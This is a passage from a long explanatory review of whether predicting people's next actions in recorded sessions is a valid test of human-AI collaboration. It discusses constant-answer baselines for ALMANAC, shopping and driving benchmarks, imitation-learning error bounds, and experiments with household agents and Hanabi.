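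The assumed even split may be wrong in different directions in the two conditions. A Guide who can't see the canvas has to rely on the Follower's reports, so Followers may have typed a larger share of the messages in those sessions. If Followers sent 60% of the messages when the Guide couldn't see the canvas and 40% when the Guide could, the baselines would be 0.44 and 0.40, and most of the apparent difference between the conditions would disappear. ALMANAC is public and records which participant took each action, so anyone can count the actual split.

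In the sessions without a live view, always answering "message" would score only 0.56 even if Followers had sent every message. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, so it must be using some information from its input. In the sessions with the live view, always answering "message" would match GPT-5.5 only if Followers had sent more than three quarters of the messages.

The weaker models also don't answer "message" every time. Llama's accuracy with the live view is about the same as the baseline, but its recall of 0.32 is above the 0.25 that a constant answer would get. It identifies some of the drawings and corrections but gets some messages wrong.

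A constant answer is also the simplest possible baseline. Actions of the same type often come in runs, as when someone erases a long line in several strokes, so a program that always predicted the Follower's previous type of action might score considerably higher. Another could learn from the 19 training sessions which type of action tends to follow each type. If a language model scores no higher than these programs, its score isn't evidence that it understood the conversation. Chen and colleagues report neither comparison.

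### Three Followers in each condition

The test questions come from six sessions, three with a live view and three without. For each condition, Chen and colleagues compared every possible set of three sessions (220 sets in one condition and 286 in the other) and chose the set whose mix of actions and mental-state labels was most like that of the remaining sessions, in both average and spread.

Matching reduces the risk that all the test pairs are unusual in the same way. It also makes the test sessions more like the training sessions than new sessions would probably be, which could inflate the scores of a model trained on those sessions. The prompted models had no such training, so the main problem with their scores is the small number of people.

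The test set is small enough that one person's habits can affect the scores. Without the live view, Followers made 74 erasures in the three test sessions, and Chen and colleagues' reported average and standard deviation imply that one Follower made 60 of them. If Followers sent half the messages, nearly a quarter of the Follower questions in that condition test whether a model notices that this one person is erasing something. A model that picked up on this habit would score several points higher than one that didn't.

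An accuracy of 0.56 on about 270 independent questions would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Questions from the same session aren't independent, so the true margin is wider. All four models answered the same questions, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests. GPT-5.5's lead with the live view is probably real for these six pairs, but it is less certain that it would hold for six others. A difference as small as that between Claude's 0.47 and Qwen's 0.46 is too small to be meaningful. Comparing the two conditions is less reliable than comparing models, because the conditions had different Followers, three in each. Separate scores for each Follower would show how much the results depend on any one of them.

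### Predicting what shoppers do

Researchers have run larger versions of the test on people shopping alone. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers to test whether simulated behaviour matched what a particular customer did next. In many earlier studies of simulated people, human judges had rated whether the behaviour seemed believable.

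The model sees a simplified version of the current web page and the session's earlier pages and actions. As in ALMANAC, the earlier actions are always the ones the customer actually took. The model first writes a reason, then chooses to click, to type and submit text, or to leave the site. The customers never recorded their reasons, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent one for each earlier action after seeing what the customer did. They say these reasons are meant to improve prediction, not to reproduce what anyone was thinking.

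The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86% of actions correctly, and the worst predicted 2.93%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The gap between 12% in shopping and 56% in the Map Task mostly reflects what the tests require. ALMANAC scores only the type of action. The shopping test has three action types, so scores as low as 3% make sense only if the model must also name the right button or link, and a page of search results may have dozens.

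*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a second shopping dataset, collected from 51 people through a browser plug-in that recorded their sessions and occasionally asked why they had just done something. It shows how much a constant-answer baseline depends on what researchers count as an action. In the full record of 28,904 actions, 66.5% are scrolls and 18% are clicks, so a program that always answered "scroll" would be right 66.5% of the time. The researchers also made a simpler version by removing scrolling, switching tabs, page navigation and some clicks that didn't seem meaningful. Clicks make up 86.3% of the remaining actions, so always answering "click" would be right 86.3% of the time. A model that predicted the type of action correctly 80% of the time would therefore beat the constant answer on the full record but not on the simpler version.

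Lu and colleagues also scored how well the model predicted whether a session would end in a purchase. They used F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.20. About 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase, so a program that predicted a purchase at the end of every session would score about 0.24, assuming the test sessions had the same mix and F1 was calculated for purchases. The comparison slightly favors this program, because the model's input may not have shown that the session was about to end, but a score of 0.20 is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

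Training changed the results more than the choice of prompted model did. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rose from 4.25% to 16.67% after training on customers' clicks, and to 17.26% when the training data included the invented reasons. It then scored higher than much larger models that had not been trained on the data. It may have learned something about how shoppers decide, or just which Amazon links people usually click, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. None of the improvement can come from modelling a teammate, because these shoppers don't have one.

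### Scoring what a message does

Two people can use different words to do the same thing in conversation. One way to allow for this is to label each message by its function, such as asking for clarification or acknowledging an instruction, and check whether the model's message and the person's get the same label.

An early example, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), compares turns written by language models with human turns at the same points in three sets of conversations. It looks for three kinds of grounding act: follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarifications. On average, GPT-3.5's turns contained 64% fewer follow-ups and 83% fewer acknowledgements than the human turns. The model never asked for clarification in two of the sets, one of emotional-support conversations and the other of attempts at persuasion.

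A model can clarify as often as people do but at the wrong moments. The study measured timing with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance-level agreement. GPT-3.5's average agreement with people was about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements, and practically zero for clarifications. Kappa has an advantage over accuracy here because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0, however common that answer is.

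These models are old, and the direction of the error has varied since. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label logs of people talking to assistants and found that the assistants acknowledged too much, which can mislead users into thinking they were understood. The assistants still rarely asked for clarification, and users did most of the clarifying.

ALMANAC already has grounding labels for the human actions, so labelling the predicted messages in the same way would show whether a model asks a question when the Follower did. Scoring only a message's function would be too lenient, because "left of the pyramid" and "right of the pyramid" are both instructions but send the Follower to different places. A fair score would have to check both the function and the place the message refers to, and could then ignore the wording.

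### How well a person could predict

No method could reach 1.00 on Follower actions, because people in the same position don't always do the same thing. For example, if six out of ten Followers who face the misplaced bridge ask about it and the other four draw a tentative line, someone who knew these odds would always predict a question and be right 60% of the time. GPT-5.5's 0.59 is close to the best possible if most moments in the Map Task are like this, but poor if most have one obvious next step.

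Chen and colleagues don't report how well people do on their test. The simplest way to find out would be to show new volunteers the same records, cut off at the same points, and have them predict the next action. Such a score is often called a human ceiling, though a model could exceed it by learning regularities that people miss.

Other studies have also learned from comparing systems with people. In the Minecraft rescue missions, human observers predicted the players' behaviour better than the software agents did, so that behaviour was more predictable than the agents' scores indicated. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, people agreed with one another significantly more than the models agreed with people about where grounding acts belong in the emotional-support conversations, so the unpredictability of human conversation can't be the only reason for the models' low agreement.

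For ALMANAC, the volunteers should include some who have played the Follower in the Map Task, since they know how tempting it is to draw before the Guide has finished. All the volunteers would need the same information as the models, including the warning that one landmark is out of place.

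## Arguments for and against treating prediction as a test of collaboration

A next-action test asks a model to predict what a person will do without working with them, so even a perfect score would measure a different skill from collaboration, the one researchers care about. The score is still useful evidence if working well with people depends on predicting what they will do.

### The case for the test

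Teammates depend on each other's next actions, so it helps to anticipate them. A Guide who expects the Follower to start drawing at the word "left" will mention the bridge before the turn. An agent that can't anticipate its partner's reaction lacks this reason to choose one wording over another. If good teamwork requires some skill at prediction but also much else, a low prediction score is stronger evidence that a model collaborates badly than a high score is that it collaborates well.

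Human records are also cheap to reuse. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 50 participants in the dataset a $25 gift card, or $1,250 in total, and researchers can test any number of models on the resulting data. Testing six models in 25 live sessions each would take 150 sessions with people, and every new model would need another 25.

The test is fairly hard to fake. An agent can win over a human judge by being fluent and agreeable, but it can't influence what a Follower typed months earlier. However, an agent that always gives the same answer can still score well, and a model whose training data included the public ALMANAC records might have memorized the answers.

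A recorded-history test also presents every model with the same situations, such as a confused Follower. In live sessions, a careful agent may never cause the misunderstanding that a careless one has to repair, so researchers can't compare how the two handle it.

Chen and colleagues call the test a diagnostic and "not the end goal". They see the deeper challenge as building agents that maintain accurate mental models throughout a collaboration. They also warn that predicting behaviour well doesn't necessarily imply predicting mental states well. For example, models always predict the Guide's type of action correctly, but they predict Guides' mental-state labels less accurately than Followers'.

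### Whose action, and from whose information

A model that plays the Follower has the Follower's map, whereas a partner has to predict the Follower's next action without seeing it.

This can change the right answer. In the suspension bridge example, a model with the Follower's map can see that the bridge isn't where the message puts it, so it has good reason to predict a question. On the Guide's map, the bridge is where the message puts it, so the Guide would reasonably but wrongly expect the Follower to draw the turn. A good Guide would then be surprised by the question and start to suspect that the maps differ. A model that already has the Follower's map doesn't need to make that inference.

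Questions about Guides may have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to base its prediction on the Follower's most recent actions, but they don't say whether they removed the drawing from the history when the Guide couldn't see the canvas. If they left it in, the model's input included wrong turns that the real Guide couldn't see.

One defence of the test is that both partners see all the messages, and predicting a Follower's response still requires working out how the Follower understood the Guide's last message. A better defence is that researchers could use the same records to test a model with only the information a partner had. They could give the model the Guide's map and the messages, include the drawing only if the Guide had the live view, and ask what the Follower did next. The difference between this score and the original one would show how much a model relies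 on information that a partner wouldn't have.

### Predicting people's mistakes

The prompt asks for the likely action rather than the best one, so a high score may mean that the model is good at imitating an ordinary participant, including their mistakes. People don't want a partner that deliberately draws a route as inaccurate as the average pair's.

But an agent can predict a mistake without making it. A driving instructor who expects a learner to brake late can keep a foot over the second brake pedal. Similarly, a Guide who expects the Follower to go round the wrong side of the pyramid can name the correct side in advance. Help is most useful when people make mistakes, and a model that always predicts the best action will not anticipate them.

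This reply works only if the model can identify the predicted action as a mistake. It might predict the wrong turn because it misread the instruction in the same way as the Follower. Also asking the model, at each point, what the Follower should do would help to tell the two cases apart. ALMANAC includes the correct route, so researchers could score the answers about drawing actions. A model that predicts the wrong turn and also gives the right one has distinguished what the person will do from what the task requires.

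### When several actions would do

A Follower who is unsure about the bridge could sensibly ask a question or draw a tentative line, but only the recorded choice counts as correct. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of research on self-driving cars, notes that tests on recorded drives often penalise valid alternatives in the same way.

All models answer the same questions, so this affects the meaning of a score more than the ranking of the models. It can still affect the ranking, because an agent that prefers to check before drawing would lose points whenever the real Follower drew without checking, even if checking was just as good.

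Asking models for probabilities would solve part of the problem. Suppose that 60% of Followers at this point ask a question and 40% draw. One model gives a question a probability of 60%, and another gives it 95%. Both rate a question as the most likely action, so both have an accuracy of 0.60. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36. The first model scores better because its probability matches how often Followers ask a question.

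Probabilities don't help if the model's suggestion was better than anything people usually do, so someone has to judge the suggestion itself. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this approach in driving research, where tests on one set of recorded drives from Waymo, a self-driving car company, include a score based on human raters. Experienced Map Task players could rate predicted actions in the same way, but the test would then be more expensive and depend on the judges' opinions.

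### Errors that the true history hides

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, shows how much a test can hide by restoring the true history after each question. The central result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the program differs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step when it is tested in situations that the expert reached. If the task lasts $T$ steps and each step can cost between 0 and 1, then

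$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat{\pi}$ is the program and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can have up to four times the extra cost.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the program's inability to get back on track after a mistake. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the program in a situation the expert never encountered, and every later step is wrong too. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps for a program with a 1% error rate when it recovers immediately and when it never recovers.

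| Steps in the task | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Upper limit ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.23 | 16 |

Models make far more errors than this on ALMANAC. Even at 60% accuracy, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) if errors are independent. The formula isn't useful at this error rate because its upper limit for ten steps is 40 errors, and at most ten are possible. A program that never recovered from its first mistake would get about 8.5 of the ten steps wrong on average, while one that recovered immediately would get four wrong.

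However, a model can complete the task without reproducing the recorded steps, and different steps may lead to a better route. The theorem also compares the program with an expert whose behaviour is worth copying, but most of ALMANAC's participants were not experts.

The harm from a wrong action also depends on how easily the expert can recover from it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a milder limit of $uT\varepsilon$ on the extra cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair the damage within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the limit grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

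In the Map Task, the Follower can recover from a mistake by asking a question or undoing a move, and a Guide with the live view can spot a wrong turn immediately. Without the view, the pair may not notice a wrong turn until the Guide's instructions stop making sense, so errors should accumulate more in those sessions.

But the milder limit uses a different error rate, measured in the situations that the program itself gets into, which a recorded-history test doesn't measure. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, addresses the same problem. It lets the program act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the program reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Researchers could adapt this into a test by letting a model play the Follower for five actions, showing the result to people who know the task, and asking them what they would do next.

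Restoring the true history lets researchers identify which kinds of situation a model handles badly, because each answer reflects a single decision. In a live session, a model's tenth action may look like a poor choice only because its third action left the map in disarray.

### What happened in driving research

Self-driving car researchers have for years compared how closely a model predicts a driver's actions on recorded drives with how well it drives in a simulator.

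In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) studied 45 models that predicted steering angles. The models learned from an automated expert in a simulated town. The researchers then tested them in a town they had not seen and compared their prediction errors with the share of trips they completed. The table shows how strongly each measure of error correlated with success, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

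| Measure of prediction error | Strength of correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, front camera, with disturbances added to the driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right, front camera | 0.65 |

The usual measure, squared error with the front camera, correlated most weakly with driving performance. Side cameras helped because they show roughly what a car sees after it has drifted off course, and the disturbances also added examples of recovery. These figures cover only the half of the models with the lowest prediction error, and narrowing the range of scores in this way usually weakens a correlation.

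Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second model could drive straight for a while, then typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A short, large error in a turn hardly changes the average error, but it can put the car into a wall. In the Map Task, a model could similarly predict long runs of ordinary drawing but fail to predict the one question that reveals the misplaced bridge.

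Codevilla and colleagues also scored three models on recordings of real driving, where each had to choose between accelerating, braking, and turning left or right. Their overall accuracy was between 78% and 83%. When the driver was going straight, all three were right about 90% of the time, but on turns their accuracy ranged from 32% to 51%. Scoring ALMANAC's questions and corrections separately might also reveal differences that don't show in the overall accuracy.

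Later work found that simple programs could do well on recorded drives. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), a small network given the car's past motion but no camera images predicted its path about as well as models that used camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that the car's own speed, acceleration and turning largely determined the predictions even of models with cameras. In the Map Task, the equivalent would be a program that repeats the Follower's previous type of action.

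Better prediction can also go with worse performance. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) compared methods that had learned from recorded drives with a rule-based method more than twenty years old. The learned methods were better at forecasting the car's motion, but the rule-based method drove better in simulation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found a similar reversal, but points out that the rule-based method may have had an advantage because the simulated cars around it followed similar rules. Live tests with simulated partners can therefore be misleading too.

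*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that recorded tests are efficient and not meaningless, and that the real issue is the choice of test data and scores. Codevilla and colleagues' results support this. They used two scores to pick the best driver from a group of models. Squared error identified the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, and a count of errors that were large relative to the correct steering angle did so in 10.

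*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports that recorded tests which take safety into account match live driving results more closely than simple distance from the recorded path does, but still rank some models in the wrong order. The survey recommends using at least one test of each kind. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also warns that accurate prediction on recorded drives doesn't guarantee reliable driving.

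*DriveE2E* (2025) uses a compromise to test driving systems. The tested car moves freely while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths without reacting to it. This approach would fail sooner in conversation. If an agent drew the turn at the point where the real Follower had asked about the bridge, the recorded Guide would answer a question the agent never asked.

The driving results apply most directly to a model that plays the Follower by imitating one, and less directly to a model that uses predictions to help a partner. A driving model's prediction becomes its action, because the car turns by the angle the model predicts. A Guide's prediction about the Follower is only an expectation, and if the Guide expects a line and gets a question, it can answer the question. On the other hand, Codevilla and colleagues' models copied an expert that knew the exact position of every vehicle and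 pedestrian. If a model can imitate such an expert accurately and still drive badly, accurate imitation of ordinary Followers is even weaker evidence of skill.

### People may treat a machine differently

ALMANAC contains only human pairs, and two experiments suggest that people behave differently when their partner is an AI system, or when they believe it is.

In the larger study, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people spent 40 minutes making advertisements with a randomly assigned partner, either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could write messages, edit text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only at the end whether their partner was a person or an agent.

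People working with the agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in all-human teams. The share of messages about the content or process of the work was 24% higher in teams with an agent, while the share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher in all-human teams. A model trained on the all-human teams would therefore predict too many edits and too large a share of social and emotional messages from someone working with the agent.

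Random assignment makes it likely that the type of partner caused these differences, but it does not show that people changed their behaviour because they thought their partner was a machine. The agent could act every ten seconds and replace whole passages at once, so people may have been responding to its pace and style. Those who recognised it as an AI did send more task-related messages and fewer social ones, but the researchers could not randomly assign who recognised it.

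In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling part of its movement. The researchers told twelve teams that their third member, "Alice", was an advanced AI, when Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well. In ten other teams, the third member was a participant who was new to the task.

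The teams with Alice passed fewer rings and talked less, and their other members made more control movements. Alice's rate of control movements was similar to that of the third member in the all-human teams. This fits the idea that people act differently when they believe their partner is a machine, but the two kinds of team also differed in other ways. Alice was an expert trained to behave consistently, and the researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases. With only 22 teams, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

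The two experiments gave opposite results on whether people communicate more or less with an AI partner. People making advertisements could hand work over by sending a message, while the spacecraft crews had to keep steering as they talked. Researchers therefore can't correct a prediction test with a single adjustment for AI partners.

People probably keep some of their habits from human teams when they work with agents. Ju and Aral cite earlier research showing that people automatically apply social rules such as politeness and turn-taking to computers. If a model learns from human pairs that people ask questions when an instruction makes no sense, that pattern may well hold for people working with agents too.

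Researchers can also apply the same test to records of people working with agents, such as the *Collaborative Gym* sessions with real users. These records would show how people treat a machine, but they would go out of date as agents changed. Ju and Aral's participants worked with a model from August 2024, and people may delegate more to a newer agent or check its work less often.

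## Experiments that measured both prediction and team success

The driving studies compared prediction with performance, but a self-driving car has no teammate. In a few other experiments, agents shared a task with a partner, so researchers could compare how well the agents predicted or modelled that partner with how well the team performed.

### Two agents in a simulated house

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, a robot and a simulated human do household tasks together, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The same language model controls both. They know the layout of the house from the start but have to find the objects. They can't send each other messages. Both can carry things, but only the simulated human can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off.

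Each agent chooses an action such as picking up a cup, the simulator carries it out, and the agent then plans again. The researchers switched three features on and off:

- Seeing the partner's state. When the two are in the same room, each agent reads a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Walking in hallway_1". It also gets whatever the partner can see at that moment.
- Sharing object knowledge. When the two are in the same room, each learns everything the other knows about where objects are. Nothing indicates that the information came from the partner.
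- Predicting the partner. Before choosing its own action, each agent has to write down what it thinks the other will do next.

Four models attempted 1,000 tasks under each of the eight combinations. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each pair completed, first without required prediction and then with it.

| What the agents shared | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
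|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Requiring predictions lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Across all 16, success fell by an average of 3.9 points.

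The researchers ran each combination only once, and a success rate from 1,000 tasks has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so chance could explain the smaller drops. Chance is much less likely to explain drops in 15 of the 16 comparisons. A result at least as lopsided would have a probability of about 1 in 2,000 if prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because they use the same tasks and only four models, but each model's average drop is at least 2.8 points.

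The exception is Llama 8B with shared object knowledge only, where success rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that this small model may have had trouble when objects turned up in new places without explanation, and that reasoning about the partner may have helped it infer who had moved them.

### Why required prediction might do harm

The researchers suggest that agents commit too early to their predictions. An agent that predicts its partner will fetch the last plate may assume the plate is dealt with, and if the partner does something else, the plate stays on the table. Unnecessary rearranging of objects fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which fits this explanation. The agents seem to have left more to each other rather than gotten in each other's way more often.

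Agents required to predict their partner's actions also mentioned the partner more often, in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, compared with 10% to 53% without the requirement. More frequent mentions are therefore poor evidence of better teamwork, at least when agents are instructed to make them.

However, the prediction step also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions. Each reply was still limited to 250 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), but it now had to contain reasoning about both agents, a prediction and the agent's own action. Agents may have planned worse because they had less room to plan. Asking them to write something equally long but unrelated to the partner, such as a description of their own last action, would show how much of the drop comes from the extra work.

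Missing information about the house does not fully explain why prediction lowered success. In a further test, the two Llama models received the location of every object at all times. Prediction still lowered success in all four comparisons, by 6.2 and 2.3 points for the 8B model and by 1.6 and 0.6 points for the 70B model, though the 70B drops are small enough to be chance.

Seeing the partner was more useful than predicting its actions. On its own, seeing the partner reduced unnecessary rearranging for all four models. For DeepSeek, the unnecessary share of rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing object knowledge shortened Gemini's and DeepSeek's sessions by about a quarter but hardly changed their success. Even when the Llama models knew where everything was, most of their unnecessary rearranging remained. The researchers conclude that this rearranging happened because both agents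 went for the same object, which knowing more about the house does not prevent.

### Recognising an action and anticipating the next one

The study also scored the predictions, in two ways. Lenient scoring counts a prediction as correct if it matches either the partner's current action or the next one, while strict scoring accepts only the next action. For example, suppose the partner is carrying a cup to a table, and the other agent reads that its partner is walking through the living room and predicts "go to the table". This prediction is correct under lenient scoring but incorrect under strict scoring, because the partner's next action is to place the cup on the table.

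Lenient scoring is reasonable because the two agents plan at different moments, so the partner is usually partway through an action when the other agent makes a prediction. But it also rewards an agent for recognising what its partner is already doing, which takes much less understanding than anticipating the partner's next action.

When the researchers rescored the same predictions strictly, average accuracy on the type of action fell from about 43% to 27%, with an average relative loss of 36.5%. When the agents had to find the objects themselves, Llama 70B with both kinds of shared information had the best strict score, 35.4%. Seeing the partner's state had raised this model's accuracy by about 14 points under lenient scoring, but only by about 7 under strict scoring. When the model already knew where every object was, its strict score reached 45.9%, and seeing the partner's state did not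 improve it.

ALMANAC's questions are always about the next recorded action, but recognition can still help answer them because a Follower often takes several actions of the same type in a row.

The household study does not report what a program would score by always giving the same prediction, but a minimum can be worked out from its other figures. Once an agent's partner has finished its share of the work, the only correct prediction is "Done". With nothing shared, 39.0% of the DeepSeek robot's predictions and 38.4% of the DeepSeek simulated human's came after the partner had finished, so always predicting "Done" would have scored at least that much. The robot scored 27.9% and the simulated human 31.2%, even with lenient scoring.

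The study has 32 such sets of predictions, one for each model, agent and combination of shared information. Always answering "Done" would have scored higher than the model in at least 7 of them under lenient scoring and 11 under strict scoring. In those cases, the agents often failed to notice that their partner had stopped, which is a serious failure in a teammate but a different one from misjudging what an active partner will do.

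### The best task solver and the weakest predictor

When the agents were not required to make predictions, DeepSeek completed the most tasks under every combination of shared information. But when the agents shared no information, its robot was the worst of the four at predicting its partner, scoring 27.9% compared with 31.8% for the much smaller Llama 8B. DeepSeek's simulated human did slightly better than Llama 8B's under lenient scoring, but both DeepSeek agents came last under strict scoring. The researchers infer that success at these tasks depends mainly on how well an agent plans its own actions.

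That may be right, but the models did not answer the same questions. Each predicted a copy of itself, and some copies may be harder to predict than others. DeepSeek's robot also faced unusually many questions whose answer was "Done", because it kept planning long after its partner had finished. A recorded-history test avoids both problems by giving every model the same record. DeepSeek was also no longer the most successful model once it had to predict. With nothing shared, it completed 75.2% of tasks and Gemini 76.0%.

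DeepSeek's weakness largely disappeared when the agents shared both kinds of information. Its lenient accuracy rose to 49.0% for the robot and 54.7% for the simulated human, compared with 55.5% and 55.8% for Llama 70B, which scored highest under the same conditions. Gemini improved about as much from object knowledge alone as from seeing its partner. The researchers suggest that it was using self-projection, which should work unusually well here because the partner runs on the same model.

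No people took part, so the drops in success may not carry over to teams that include a person. The four models were not the strongest available in 2026. The two Llama models date from 2024, and the researchers ran the larger one in a compressed form. Stronger models might predict well enough to benefit, but the results for these four show no clear trend in that direction. Prediction reduced success less for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B when both knew where every object was, but DeepSeek had the largest drop in the study.

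### Learning to cooperate with a model of people

Predictions of human behaviour can also help an agent before it meets its partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explored this idea in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people playing the game.
2. Train a program, called an imitator, to predict what the people in the records did next.
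3. Have the imitator play as the partner while a second agent learns, by trial and error, to score well with it.

The second agent then plays with real people. The imitator has to behave roughly like a person but doesn't have to be a good teammate.

The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The agent can excel with those copies by developing conventions that nobody else knows, and then fail with an unfamiliar partner.

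*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints to decide which cards to play. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. The meaning of a hint depends heavily on convention, because a hint about a card may also be meant as an instruction to play it now.

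The researchers tested each method in two ways. Its agent played 1,000 games with programs that stand in for human players, which the researchers had trained on more than 100,000 human games. It also received records of human games that it had not seen and gave a probability for each possible next action. If $p_t(a_t)$ is the probability that the agent gave to the action the person actually took at step $t$, the prediction loss over $N$ steps is

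$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t(a_t)$$

A lower loss is better. Giving the actual action a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, while giving it 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The table shows the results for two-player games. The methods that learned from human games had only 1,858 games to learn from.

| Method | Uses human games | Average team score | Prediction loss |
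|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Learning with an imitator | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then self-play kept close to it | Yes | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation only | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning, fictitious co-play and other-play are ways of preparing an agent for unfamiliar partners without human data.

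The imitator made the best predictions but was the worst teammate, and more than half of its games ended with a score of 0. It had learned from only a small set of mostly successful games, so its errors probably accumulated.

Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between prediction performance and team success was −0.21, where 1 would mean that the methods came in the same order on both measures. With so few methods, this can't be distinguished from no relation.

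But agents that practised with the same imitator scored 19.41, nearly twice as much as agents that learned by self-play. When the researchers trained the imitator on the full set of human games, agents that practised with it scored 22.59, about the same as the stand-ins for human players.

The agents that practised with the imitator, a model of people, had a very high prediction loss because the test treats an agent's own choice of move as its guess about the person. These agents learned which move works best with a human-like partner, and they probably put nearly all their confidence in that move, even where people often choose another. The knowledge of what people do is in the imitator, which is no longer needed after training. An agent can therefore be well prepared for human partners and still score poorly on a prediction test.

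The stand-ins for human players show a similar trade-off. The researchers first trained them to imitate people, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. The two trained for two-player games became 3 and 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting people, but their average scores with copies of themselves rose by 3 and 4 points out of 25. In three-player games, the scores rose by about 14 and 16 points.

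These stand-ins are still programs. They also began as imitators, which may have given an advantage to the agents that practised with an imitator. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real check on the stand-ins is having them play with people.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had earlier tested the practice method with people. Its agents played Hanabi with strangers of varying skill, and random usernames and built-in delays helped to hide which players were agents. With these partners, an agent that had practised with an imitator and a second agent, piKL3, both did better than human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts still did better than the agents when the partner was another expert, though each group played few games and the margins of error are large.

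An agent can play well with human-like partners without a model of people. Off-belief learning, which used no human games, had the highest score in the two-player table.

Most of these agents were not language models. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training for Hanabi. In two-player games it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt explained the human players' conventions. In three-player games it averaged over 14 with either prompt, more than any other method that used only the small set of human games or no human games, but the researchers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare. They had DeepSeek-R1 play only 100 games and did not test its predictions, so the Hanabi results don't show whether prediction and team success are correlated in language models.

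### An agent that reasons about its human partner

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each participant cooked burgers with an agent built on GPT-4o mini in a kitchen adapted from the Overcooked research game. The team lost points for each order that expired before it was filled.

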